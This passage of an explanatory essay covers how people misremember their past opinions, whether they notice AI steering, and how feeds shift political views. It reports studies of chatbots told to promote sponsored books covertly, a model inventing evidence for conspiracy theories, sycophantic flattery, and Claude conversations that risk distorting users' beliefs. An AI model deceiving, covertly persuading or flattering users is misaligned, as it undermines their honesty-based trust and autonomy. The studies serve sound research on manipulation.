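| Answer after reading | 4.02 | 3.92 |
| Original answer as remembered | 3.58 | 3.48 |

In the first experiment, the share of the change that had carried over into memory was:

(3.58 − 2.23) ÷ (4.02 − 2.23) = 1.35 ÷ 1.79 ≈ 0.75

The second experiment gives the same figure. On average, then, these students remembered only about a quarter of the change they had undergone.

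Part of this comes from how the researchers selected students. Some people who give an extreme answer would give a milder one on another day, whatever they read in between. The students who read a text that agreed with them show how large this effect was. In the first experiment, their beliefs also became 0.42 points milder, and they remembered their original answers as 0.42 points milder than they were. Subtracting these amounts leaves a 1.37-point change in belief and a 0.93-point shift in memory, which is about 68% as large. The same calculation for the second experiment gives about 62%.

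Students who understood the text better, recognising more of its sentences or listing more of its evidence, were no more accurate about their earlier beliefs. The students stated their current belief before recalling their earlier one, but the order made no difference when Wolfe and Williams varied it in later research. The topic probably did matter, because people may remember firmer beliefs better. Wolfe and Williams chose spanking partly because few students had children, so few were likely to have firm views.

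### The 2016 US election

*From Primary to Presidency* tested how well people remember opinions they formed outside a laboratory. It followed 602 American adults, recruited online, through the 2016 presidential election. In May they rated Donald Trump, Hillary Clinton, Ted Cruz and Bernie Sanders from 0 to 100. Just before the election, 414 of them rated the candidates again and tried to recall their ratings from May. In January 2017, 329 did the same for their pre-election ratings.

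People remembered their past opinions as more like their present ones than they had been. For example, Democrats who had preferred someone else to Clinton rated her 42 on average in May and 51 before the election, but remembered their May rating as 47. Across all four candidates, people's pre-election ratings predicted what they remembered more strongly (a weight of 0.58) than their actual May ratings did (0.37). The January survey gave nearly identical weights.

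Those weights probably overstate the bias. People gave their current and remembered ratings in the same survey, on the same sliding scale. If someone felt unusually positive about Clinton that day, both ratings would have gone up, even if their memory was no worse than anyone else's. The spanking experiments avoid this problem because the researchers assigned the texts at random.

In the last survey, the researchers explained how current attitudes can distort memory and asked participants whether this might have happened to them. Participants admitted the possibility in only 24% of 326 answers. One person whose rating of Trump or Clinton had changed by more than 30 points replied, "I feel the same way now as then". The 24% may be a little low, because the researchers counted answers that didn't mention memory as denials. The more confident people were in their memory of May, the more closely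 it followed their current view.

People who admitted they might be biased showed less bias in recalling their May ratings, but not their pre-election ratings, so it is unclear whether knowing about the bias reduces it.

Participants remembered their choice of candidate much better than their ratings. About nine in ten Democrats correctly recalled whether Clinton had been their choice in the primary. Among Republicans who had preferred someone other than Trump, 25% wrongly remembered preferring Trump, while 13% of Trump's early supporters made the opposite mistake. The difference could be due to chance. A rating of 42 is easy to forget, while choosing a candidate is an action that people may well talk about.

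### Two citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly should make it easier for people to notice that they have changed their minds, since they attend to hear arguments and reconsider. In 2006, 135 people in south-western Finland spent a day discussing whether the country should build another nuclear power plant. In 2012, 207 people discussed immigration over two days. Both assemblies had moderators and gave participants information about the topic. Before and after the discussions, the first group answered eight questions about nuclear power and the second answered fourteen about immigration. Participants in both groups were asked whether they thought their position had changed.

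Most participants thought their position hadn't changed, including 78% in the nuclear assembly and 72% in the immigration assembly. Their answers corresponded only weakly to the measured changes, though they were best at noticing when they had switched sides. In the immigration assembly, people who said their position had changed had switched sides on an average of 3.1 questions, but those who said it hadn't had still switched on 1.9. In the nuclear assembly, the averages were 2.8 and 1.8.

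Participants who had moved further toward the side they already favoured were less likely than others to say that their position had changed. The researchers concluded that people become more extreme without realising it. But the result may partly reflect what people understand by a change of position, since someone who goes from mildly to strongly opposing immigration could reasonably say that her position is the same and she now holds it more firmly.

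The researchers also had some nuclear groups write a joint statement instead of voting in secret, and put people who disagreed together in some immigration groups. Neither arrangement made participants noticeably better at recognising how their opinions had changed.

### Why memory follows the present view

One explanation is that people reconstruct their past opinions from whatever comes to mind most easily, which is usually their present opinion and the reasons for it. If so, their memories should err toward their present view, and err more when that view has changed more. Wolfe and Williams found this pattern. After they accounted for how far a student's belief had moved, the text she had read made no further difference to how she remembered her earlier belief.

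The psychologist Michael Ross proposed in 1989 that people also rely on theories about which of their characteristics are stable. Someone who assumes that her political opinions rarely change will infer that she thought the same last year. His proposal also predicts that people who expect to have changed will make the opposite error and overestimate how much they changed, and researchers have found this too. People who have just finished a self-improvement course are more likely to remember themselves as different before it, and people tend to exaggerate how much their personalities have improved. If Anna thought of herself as someone who had seen through a popular mistake, she might remember having supported rent caps more strongly than she did.

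There may also have been little to remember. A student who had hardly thought about spanking may have made up her answer during the survey and never stored it in memory. If so, people should have poor memory for passing opinions and better memory for ones they have held for a long time or acted on, and trying harder shouldn't help much. CIDRAP's *Partial recall* describes research in which people recalled, in late 2022 or 2023, what they had thought and done during the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020 or early 2021. The researchers offered money for better recall and still found signs that people's beliefs had skewed their memories. That counts against the idea that people remember accurately but prefer to appear consistent.

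The three explanations are compatible. If the old answer is missing from memory, a person has to work it out, and she can easily do so by starting from her present view and assuming that she hasn't changed. How much each explanation contributes affects how she could recover the old answer. If Anna's January opinion is still in her memory, a reminder of a conversation from that month might bring it back. If she never stored it, she can recover it only from something she wrote down or told someone at the time.

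Going back to an old belief may affect the present one. In *Verification of past beliefs influences current beliefs*, Wolfe, Williams and colleagues (2024) had people read a text that contradicted their view of television violence. Some verified their original belief before reporting their current one, and this influenced what they reported.

### Asking people how much they changed

Anna's friend might ask whether her feed had changed her mind. Pollsters often ask such questions, and the answers can be badly misleading. Before Alabama's 2017 Senate election, a polling firm asked voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct against the Republican candidate, Roy Moore, made them more or less likely to support him, and 29% said more likely. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, argue that many of these voters meant that they supported Moore anyway. People who want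 to say where they stand will use a question about change to do so. When Graham and Coppock let people state their opinion first, they exaggerated the change much less.

Graham and Coppock (2021) recommend asking people what they think now, and then what they would think if they had never learned the information. This version isn't fully accurate either, but it came closer than the usual question to the effects that randomised experiments measured. The usual question also got the direction of an effect wrong far more often. The four corrections in *Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021), Public Opinion Quarterly 85(1)* don't affect that result.

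Donald Trump's criminal conviction in May 2024 gave researchers a chance to compare people's accounts of how an event had affected their views with repeated interviews of the same people. More than 60% of Trump's existing supporters said the verdict made them more likely to vote for him, but their recorded voting intentions hardly changed. Before the verdict, researchers had used the recommended kind of question to predict that a conviction would reduce his support among these voters by about 10 percentage points, and that prediction was also wrong.

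People can fail to notice that their views have changed, and they can also report changes that didn't happen. If Anna told her friend that the posts about landlords had made her much more sceptical, she may have been just as sceptical before she read them.

### Changes that are only noise

A person's recorded answers can also change when their view has not. People often give different answers to the same question at different times, perhaps because they have no settled opinion, because different considerations come to mind, or because the question is vague. Someone who scores 60 one month and 50 the next may be right to say that their view hasn't changed.

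Suppose that Anna's ratings vary at random with an SD of 10 points, even when her opinion stays the same. The difference between two ratings varies more than either rating does:

√(10² + 10²) ≈ 14 points

A change of 10 points, such as from 55 to 45, would then be unremarkable. Anna's change of 35 points is about 2.5 standard deviations. If the variation followed a bell curve, a change that large in either direction would happen by chance only about once in 80 times, so her opinion has almost certainly changed.

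### Changes made for good reasons

Failing to notice a change in one's view doesn't show that anything was wrong with the change. People sensibly revise many beliefs without keeping track, including beliefs about how long their commute takes or which colleagues are reliable. A student who read sound research on spanking and adjusted her view may have responded well to the evidence, even if she later misremembered her original view. Noticing a change doesn't make it reasonable either, since a person can know that she has changed her mind and still have done so for bad reasons.

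Forgetting that an opinion has changed causes trouble when a person needs to know its history. Christman's test is whether Anna would feel alienated from her opinion if she knew how it arose, and she can't apply it while she thinks the opinion is years old. She may also take it for one of the stable beliefs that Sayre-McCord and Smith call characteristic of her, though she has held it for at most three months. And she may trust it too much, because an opinion that seems to have survived years of news and argument looks better tested than a new one. Wolfe and Williams add that people who think their beliefs never change may see less point in engaging with evidence against them.

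### What Anna remembers

The spanking experiments give a rough idea of what Anna might recall. If three quarters of the change carried over into her memory, she would remember her January rating as:

70 − (0.75 × 35) ≈ 44

That is slightly below the midpoint, so she would sincerely remember being a mild sceptic. If only 60% carried over, she would remember a rating of 49, or no clear opinion. These figures are averages from students who read about another subject. Anna is more likely than most people to notice her change, because she switched sides. If she signed a petition for the cap in January, or argued for it at dinner, she would probably remember that better than a numerical rating.

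Her claim may also be partly true. Someone who rates her support at 70 usually has some doubts, and Anna may accurately remember worrying in January that landlords would sell. But she has forgotten that this worry mattered much less to her then than her concern for tenants who might have to move. She can therefore remember a real doubt in detail and still be wrong about her overall view at the time.

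## Do people notice when an AI system is steering them?

Anna would depend less on her memory if she could notice an influence while it was acting on her. Psychologists use the term "persuasion knowledge" for a person's awareness that someone is trying to influence her and how they are doing it. Suppose Anna thought the chatbot's explanation of rent control was fair. Her impression is good evidence only if people usually notice when a chatbot is steering them.

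### Choosing an e-book

The most direct test of whether people notice AI steering is a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers' software randomly designated a fifth of the books each reader saw as "sponsored", so without any influence, readers would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

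Each reader used one of five versions of the shop:

- a search engine that put sponsored books at the top of each page
- a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally
- a chatbot with instructions to persuade readers to choose sponsored books
- the same persuasive chatbot, with a warning beforehand and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book
- the persuasive chatbot with a further instruction to hide its purpose

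Five leading language models ran the chatbots, and the researchers found no clear differences between them.

| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Persuasive chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chatbot with warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
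| Persuasive chatbot hiding its purpose | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

Moving from a search engine to a chatbot made little difference to how many readers chose a sponsored book, but instructing the chatbot to persuade raised the share by 34 percentage points, which means it changed the choice of about one reader in three. Many of the others who chose a sponsored book would have done so anyway. A reader who learned that her book was sponsored therefore couldn't tell whether the chatbot had changed her choice.

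The persuasive chatbots praised sponsored books, linked them to the reader's tastes and wrote an average of 67 more words about them. They also gave more warnings about the other books and described them more flatly. They seldom made claims that the catalogue showed to be false. The warnings and flat descriptions were better predictors of a reader choosing a sponsored book than any form of praise. This doesn't prove that they worked best, because the models adapted their methods to each reader. A reader watching for exaggerated praise could easily overlook a flat description of a book she would have liked more.

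### Who noticed

After choosing, readers said whether they had perceived any bias or promotional steering. Those who had then named the books they thought the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of those named books that really were sponsored, and anyone who reported no bias scores zero. If a reader named three books and two were sponsored, for example, she would score 67%. The average for the persuasive chatbot is the share of readers who reported bias multiplied by how accurate those readers were:

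0.223 × 0.801 ≈ 0.179

So the score is low because few readers noticed anything. Those who did notice were usually right about which books the chatbot was promoting.

When the chatbot hid its purpose, 14.6% of readers reported bias, compared with 11.7% for the search engine, a difference that chance could explain. The people who reported bias in the search engine were mostly guessing, since only 24% of the books they named were sponsored. The figure was 68% for the chatbot that hid its purpose, so some of its users had noticed real bias. Hiding the purpose made the chatbot less persuasive, but readers still chose sponsored books far more often than with the neutral chatbot.

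These percentages include readers who chose other books, some of whom may have noticed the promotion and resisted it, so the share who noticed could be even lower among readers the chatbot persuaded.

Readers who saw the warning and labels made sponsored choices 5.7 points less often. This difference could be due to chance, but the true reduction could also be as large as 15 points. Of these readers, 60% reported no bias, even though the researchers had told them that the chatbot would promote some books. Salvi and colleagues suggest that readers saw the labels without connecting them to the way the chatbot described the books. Some readers may also have taken "bias" to mean something hidden, which would exclude open advertising.

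### After the debriefing

Readers could keep their book or take a dollar. Of the 404 who used the persuasive chatbot, about 38% kept the book. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. 26 readers switched from the book to the dollar and 5 switched from the dollar to the book, which left 32% with a book. About one in six of those who had first kept their book gave it up, compared with about one in thirteen in the search group.

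Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot created genuine conviction, because readers kept the books it had promoted about as often as readers in the other groups kept theirs. But the conviction can't have been strong, since most people in every group preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40. A reader could also keep her book while accepting that the chatbot had steered her, because the researchers had chosen the sponsored books at random and she could still expect to enjoy it.

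### From books to political beliefs

A reader who asks for a novel often has no opinion about the books a chatbot suggests, and a poor choice does her little harm. Anna already had a view on rent caps and a friend to argue with about it. So the 61.2% figure isn't an estimate of how many voters a chatbot could convert. Measuring political effects requires studies of political opinions.

Readers' failure to notice the steering may carry over better to political topics. They knew the alternatives mainly from the chatbot's descriptions, and someone who asks a chatbot about rent control may likewise hear the other side only in its summary. But people may be more watchful about politics than about novels, and a chatbot that openly argues for one side is easier to recognise as a persuader than one that recommends books. The study also covered only one session, and repeated use could make people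 more suspicious or build trust that makes them easier to steer.

### Discounting a source that seems wrong

People can also know that a source is unreliable and still underestimate its effect on them. In one experiment in Glickman and Sharot's *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), 120 people watched a cloud of moving dots and estimated what percentage moved right. After each estimate, they saw an algorithm's answer. One algorithm was always correct, one overestimated by about 25 points, and one made large random errors in both directions.

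People gave each estimate before they saw the algorithm's answer to that round, so they couldn't copy it. After working with the biased algorithm, they overestimated by 2.7 points on average, compared with 0.6 before. With the accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. Glickman and Sharot found that the two effects were equally large on a common scale, but participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them considerably more.

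The effects were small, and it isn't obvious how to compare a gain in accuracy with a growing bias. Some participants may have taken "influenced" to mean that they had decided to follow the algorithm. If so, they may have described their decisions correctly and missed only the gradual drift in their estimates. In a follow-up, 50 people worked only with the biased algorithm, and for longer. Their bias averaged 5 points and grew over time.

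Anna could make this mistake about her feed. If she thinks angry posts about landlords are unreliable, she may conclude that they can't have affected her, when she knows only that she didn't decide to believe them.

### Persuasive falsehoods

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether people react differently to an AI that misleads them than to one that corrects them. Each of 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a language model then argued for or against it. In most of the experiments, the model had permission to invent evidence.

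The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. About 27% of the checkable claims the model made in support of the theories were false, compared with 12% of those it made against them. Yet participants rated the model that promoted the theory more highly:

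| Rating | AI arguing for the theory | AI arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of arguments (1 to 5) | 4.11 | 3.84 |
| New information (1 to 10) | 6.15 | 5.14 |
| Adversarial to collaborative (−2 to 2) | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Rise in trust in AI (7-point scale) | 0.52 | 0.37 |

The standard version of GPT-4o produced much the same pattern, though its difference in trust could be due to chance. Costello and colleagues suggest that people found the first AI more collaborative because it supported something they already half believed.

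Participants rated the two AIs as equally biased, which was reasonable because both had instructions to argue for one side. They missed that one was much less honest, even though the consent form included a warning that information in the study might be inaccurate.

In another experiment, the researchers told the model to use only accurate claims. It still raised belief in the theories by 4.6 points, partly by selecting true facts and leaving out their context. Someone who checked each claim would have found little wrong.

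Participants' new beliefs were easy to reverse. In the first experiment, after the researchers revealed the deception and a second AI went through the false claims, belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. A person can therefore be fairly convinced of something and still drop it within minutes if someone shows her what is wrong with the evidence.

### Agreement that seems objective

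An AI can also steer people by flattering them or agreeing with them too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic AI or a critical one. Those who talked to the sycophantic AI rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they were, and were less willing to make amends. They also trusted their AI more and thought its answers were better.

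Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that participants rated sycophantic and non-sycophantic AI as objective at the same rate, perhaps partly because the sycophantic answers often sounded neutral. When a user asked whether it was wrong to have lied to a girlfriend for two years about being unemployed, a model called the behaviour "unconventional" and attributed it to a wish to understand the relationship. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, says that users know chatbots flatter them but don't realise that the flattery makes them more self-centred and dogmatic.

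In a 2025 preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues report that some participants called the sycophantic AI "fair" or "free from bias". Participants who talked to the critical AI mentioned objectivity about as often. The critical AI wasn't neutral either, because it was instructed to treat the user's actions as unjustified. A fair-minded participant might well have found the two equally objective.

The comparison is more informative in the experiments where people read about an invented conflict, because the critical answer there matched the verdict of a large online community. In one of these experiments, the sycophantic answer had a stronger effect on people who thought its source was objective. These people may have differed in other ways too, but the result suggests that flattery works better when its source seems objective.

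Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found that people thought chatbots that agreed with them were unbiased and chatbots that disagreed were highly biased. The study focused particularly on polarizing political topics, according to Tech Policy Press's *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*. The agreeing chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, mainly by presenting facts from only one side, but people enjoyed the conversations because the chatbots validated them. Someone who discounted the compliments would still be left with the one-sided facts.

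If Anna judges bias in this way, the same explanation of rent control would have seemed slanted to her in January, when she supported the cap, and fair in April. Her impression would reflect her opinion of the cap more than the quality of the explanation.

Agreement can mislead people without any flattery or false statements. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people used a chatbot to help them discover a rule about numbers, which was that the numbers had to be even. Someone who guessed that they had to rise by two might see 8, 10, 12, which fits both her guess and the real rule. An ordinary chatbot behaved just like one told to give examples that confirmed the user's guess. Only 5.9% of the ordinary chatbot's users found the rule, compared with 29.5% of people who saw random even numbers. The chatbot's users became very sure of their guesses on little evidence.

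### Real conversations with Claude

Experiments can't show how often such things happen in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked at the time. It used an automated system to look for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning that they could distort a user's beliefs, lead her to make value judgments that aren't really her own, or lead her to act against her values.

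The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Milder cases were more frequent. Problems were concentrated in personal areas such as relationships and health. Claude sometimes endorsed users' elaborate stories of persecution, or wrote complete romantic messages that users apparently sent with few or no changes.

Sharma and colleagues also found that, among conversations users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. Few users rate their conversations, and those who do may not be typical. The system also flagged conversations where something could go wrong, whether or not it did, and some users may have wanted someone to tell them what to do. Still, the ratings don't suggest that users generally recognise such conversations as bad for them.

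A few users who had sent messages that Claude wrote for them later came back and expressed regret, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Their regret resembles the alienation in Christman's account of autonomy, but they felt it only after acting on the advice. The study can't show how many other users felt regret without telling Claude, or how many felt none.

### Trust, satisfaction and free choice

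Users' satisfaction with an AI system is poor evidence that it didn't steer them. In the e-book study, readers rated their experience at 4.16 out of 5 with both the neutral chatbot and the persuasive one, and at 3.85 with the search engine. They evidently liked using a chatbot, whether or not it was steering them. Readers in every group were also about equally confident that their book was a good fit.

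Feeling that one chose freely is not a much more reliable sign that one wasn't steered. About 78% of the readers who used the persuasive chatbot reported no steering, and 85% did when the chatbot hid its purpose. Some of them were right that it hadn't changed their choice, but they couldn't have known this just from feeling no pressure.

Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, whether the AI was arguing for a conspiracy theory or against it. Trust can make a person easier to correct as well as to mislead. Frequent AI users were harder to persuade in either direction.

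Finding an argument unpersuasive isn't a reliable sign of having resisted it either. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people wear headsets and argue with a chatbot that sometimes received data on their heart rate and pupil size. The researchers told participants about the sensing after two of the four conversations. Participants then rated the chatbot as less persuasive, but their opinions moved toward its position about as much as before. With so few people, the study could have missed a real drop in opinion change, and the lower ratings may have had other causes, such as tiredness.

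Noticing something specific is more useful than a general feeling of unease. Readers who noticed the persuasive chatbot's promotion named the right books about 80% of the time. So if Anna remembers that the chatbot spent four paragraphs on landlords selling their flats and one dry sentence on tenants facing displacement, she has a better reason to be suspicious. She can also check her memory if she kept the conversation.

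## How far do feeds and targeted messages shift political views?

Since Anna can't rely on noticing when something steers her, she needs to know roughly how much influence to expect. If feeds usually moved people's opinions by 30 points on a 100-point scale, she would have good reason to go through her viewing history even without any sign of steering, but if the usual shift were one point, she would do better to examine other influences. Researchers have estimated these effects by randomly assigning people to different feeds, or by having chatbots and human persuaders argue with them.

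### How a feed ranks posts

A recommendation system first gathers posts it could show a user, often including some from accounts she doesn't follow. For each post, it predicts how likely she is to like it, comment on it, repost it or keep watching, based on what she and similar users did before. It combines these predictions into a score and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. A simplified score with three kinds of engagement might be:

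score = (1 × chance of a like) + (5 × chance of a repost) + (10 × chance of a comment)

The company chooses the weights, here 1, 5 and 10, according to how much it values each kind of engagement. Suppose Anna has a 4% chance of liking a report on rents from the national statistics office, a 0.5% chance of reposting it and a 0.5% chance of commenting on it. For an angry post about a landlord, the chances are 3%, 2% and 3%.

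Report: (1 × 0.04) + (5 × 0.005) + (10 × 0.005) = 0.115

Angry post: (1 × 0.03) + (5 × 0.02) + (10 × 0.03) = 0.43

The angry post goes to the top, even though Anna is less likely to like it. The calculation doesn't include whether either post is true or which side it supports. If she comments on the angry post, even to disagree, the system will predict more comments from her on similar posts and rank those posts higher.

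On X, formerly Twitter, the choice of feed changes which posts users see. In 2023 they could choose a chronological feed, with the latest posts from accounts they followed, or an algorithmic feed, which added posts from other accounts and changed the order. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) compared the first 100 posts that several hundred users would see in each feed. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the chronological feed. News organisations supplied 11% of the posts in the algorithmic feed and 27% in the chronological one. Political activists supplied 27% of the posts in the algorithmic feed and 22% in the chronological one.

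### From ranking to opinion

A feed's ranking algorithm can change opinions most directly by changing the evidence people see, for example by showing someone only the studies on one side of a question. It can also change whom they follow. If Anna's feed shows her a campaigner against rent control and she follows him, she will probably keep seeing his posts even if she later turns the algorithm off.

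Ranking also affects which opinions seem common. Someone whose feed is full of complaints about rent caps may conclude, contrary to polls, that most voters oppose them, and take that as a reason to oppose them too. That would be sensible if the posts were a fair sample of public opinion, but the ranking favours posts people are most likely to react to. The experiments on X measured participants' own opinions rather than their impressions of what other people thought, so they can't show how much this matters.

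### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. A. M. Guess and colleagues published the results in *Science* in 2023. These users saw substantially different political content and used the platforms less, but the change did not detectably affect their political attitudes or polarisation. Other studies of Meta's platforms, which Gauthier and colleagues also cite, found that users saw many posts from like-minded people but that this did not measurably affect their attitudes.

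These experiments measured what happens when an algorithm stops choosing posts for people who are used to it. If the algorithm had already changed their opinions, or led them to follow new accounts, turning it off for a few months might not undo this. A better test would also turn the algorithm on for people who had been avoiding it.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues ran both tests at once in the summer of 2023, without X's cooperation. They recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each to the algorithmic or the chronological feed, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed, the default, before the study, and the rest had been using the chronological feed.

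Effects in the table are in standard deviations. For political attitudes, a positive number means a shift toward conservative views or, on Ukraine, pro-Kremlin views.

| | Turning the algorithm on | Turning it off |
|---|---|---|
| All attitudes to policies and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump is unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
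| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Party loyalty and hostility to the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |

Turning on X's feed algorithm made people use X more and moved their opinions on current issues to the right, but it didn't change which party they supported or how they felt about the other party. Chance could explain every effect of turning the algorithm off. The algorithm also promoted conservative posts, which made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. The difference was smaller for liberal posts, which made up 33% of the algorithmic feed and 32% of the chronological one.

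An average of 0.12 SD is small. If opinions on rent caps have an SD of 25 points, as attitudes did in the 1,500-person chatbot experiment, it would be a shift of about 3 points. But a small average shift can still account for a noticeable share of the people who hold a particular view. Among users who started on the chronological feed, 25.2% of those who switched called the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. If the algorithm turned nobody against that view, the share of believers in the first group who held it because of the switch was:

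(25.2 − 19.6) ÷ 25.2 ≈ 0.22

So about one in five people in the algorithmic group who held this view would not have held it on the chronological feed. The share would be higher if the algorithm also pushed some people the other way. The margin of error is wide, from about 3% to 40%, but if the share is near one in five, most of them would have held the view anyway.

The results probably don't apply equally to everyone. Republicans and independents accounted for most of the change and Democrats' views hardly moved, but the sample was too small to be sure of this difference. The study also covered only one platform during one summer, and a company can change its algorithm at any time without telling anyone.

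### Why turning the algorithm off changed so little

The study is unlikely to have missed an effect of turning the algorithm off, because about three times as many people took part in that comparison as in the other. A shift of 0.12 SD back to the left would almost certainly have shown up.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people followed. Among users who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithm followed conservative accounts by the end, against 8.0% of those who stayed. If both groups then used the chronological feed, those who had switched would see 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those who had stayed, though this figure comes from the minority of participants who ran a browser extension. Someone who turns the algorithm off still follows the accounts it led her to follow, so she continues to see their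 posts.

The two groups of users may also have differed from the start. People on the chronological feed had chosen it, and they were older, better educated and heavier users of X. Adjusting for these differences didn't change the results, but Gauthier and colleagues accept that they couldn't adjust for traits such as a desire for control. People who dislike software choosing what they see might react differently when it starts to do so.

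Another, simpler possible explanation is that people who learn an argument from a post still know it after the post has gone. In either case, Anna couldn't undo her feed's effect by switching to a chronological one, and if her opinion stayed at 35 after the switch, the feed could still have influenced it.

### Hostile posts and YouTube recommendations

A 2025 experiment in *Science* used a browser extension to reorder posts in X's algorithmic feed, moving those that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility toward the other party up or down. Gauthier and colleagues report that this affected how participants felt about the opposing party. In their own experiment, X's algorithm did not affect those feelings. The results are compatible because the extension targeted the posts most likely to affect those feelings, whereas switching between X's two feeds changes many kinds of content at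 once. A company could therefore raise or lower hostility between parties by changing its ranking, even if its present ranking has no such effect on average.

Researchers studying YouTube have mostly looked for "filter bubbles", in which recommendations give people more and more of what they already agree with. Gauthier and colleagues cite several studies of YouTube and Google's search engine that found little evidence of filter bubbles. These findings count against the popular idea that recommendations steadily pull ordinary viewers toward extreme content.

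The absence of a filter bubble doesn't rule out other kinds of influence. On X, conservative posts made up 5.4% of the political posts in Democrats' chronological feeds and 9.3% in their algorithmic feeds. The algorithm showed Democrats slightly more from the other side, which is the opposite of a filter bubble, but it still favoured one side overall.

### Personalised messages

Unlike a feed, which chooses among posts that other people wrote, a campaign can write a different message for each voter. Microtargeting means using data about individuals to choose messages that suit them. It became a common worry after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that collected Facebook users' data.

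Experiments suggest that microtargeting adds little to a good general argument. In the 2025 study of 19 language models, tailoring arguments to people's attitudes and demographics "did not do very much", in Simon's summary. Argyle (2025) used GPT-4 to present arguments about immigration and schools in four ways, including a generic message, a message tailored to the reader and a chatbot that asked questions so that people would persuade themselves. According to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026), people moved about 2.5 to 4 points toward the opposing argument, and neither tailoring nor conversation did much better than the generic message.

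Every version of the message in Argyle's study contained the same facts and claims, so the study tested whether presenting an argument differently to different people helps, but not whether choosing different arguments for them does. For example, a campaign that knew Anna worried about the supply of flats could talk to her about landlords selling, and to her neighbour about neglected repairs.

Personalisation had a clearer effect in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an experiment in which people ranked options with help from an AI that favoured one ranking. When the AI personalised its advice using the participant's context, people reconsidered more often and ended up with rankings closer to the AI's, even though the AI gave them no new evidence. They felt more influenced but didn't rate the AI any worse. The task wasn't political, and people may have firmer views about immigration than about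 how to rank a list.

Studies also disagree about whether a conversation persuades people more than a single message. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, a difference of 2.9 points. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 52%, or 3.6 points. These figures imply that the message alone moved people by about 7 points. Argyle found little benefit from conversation, perhaps because the conversations in that study contained the same arguments as the messages. A model that is free to add facts can fit many more of them into a conversation than into 200 words.

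### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Participants in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

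The researchers chose their best amateurs through a tournament of 1,154 people. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and 19 professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

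| Human persuaders | Average shift, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best amateurs | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Forty-three of the debaters then spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They used more facts afterwards but were still 4.1 points behind the AI.

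The AI lost its lead only when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. It then did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Without those limits, it wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters had written 54 words and taken about a minute and a half.

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI's advantage came from supplying more information. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in the groups' persuasiveness. This is a correlation, and slowing the AI changed the length and pace of its replies as well as the number of claims. But the number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of words did, and participants rated the slower AI lower mainly on the strength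 of its arguments and how much they had learned. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making claims up.

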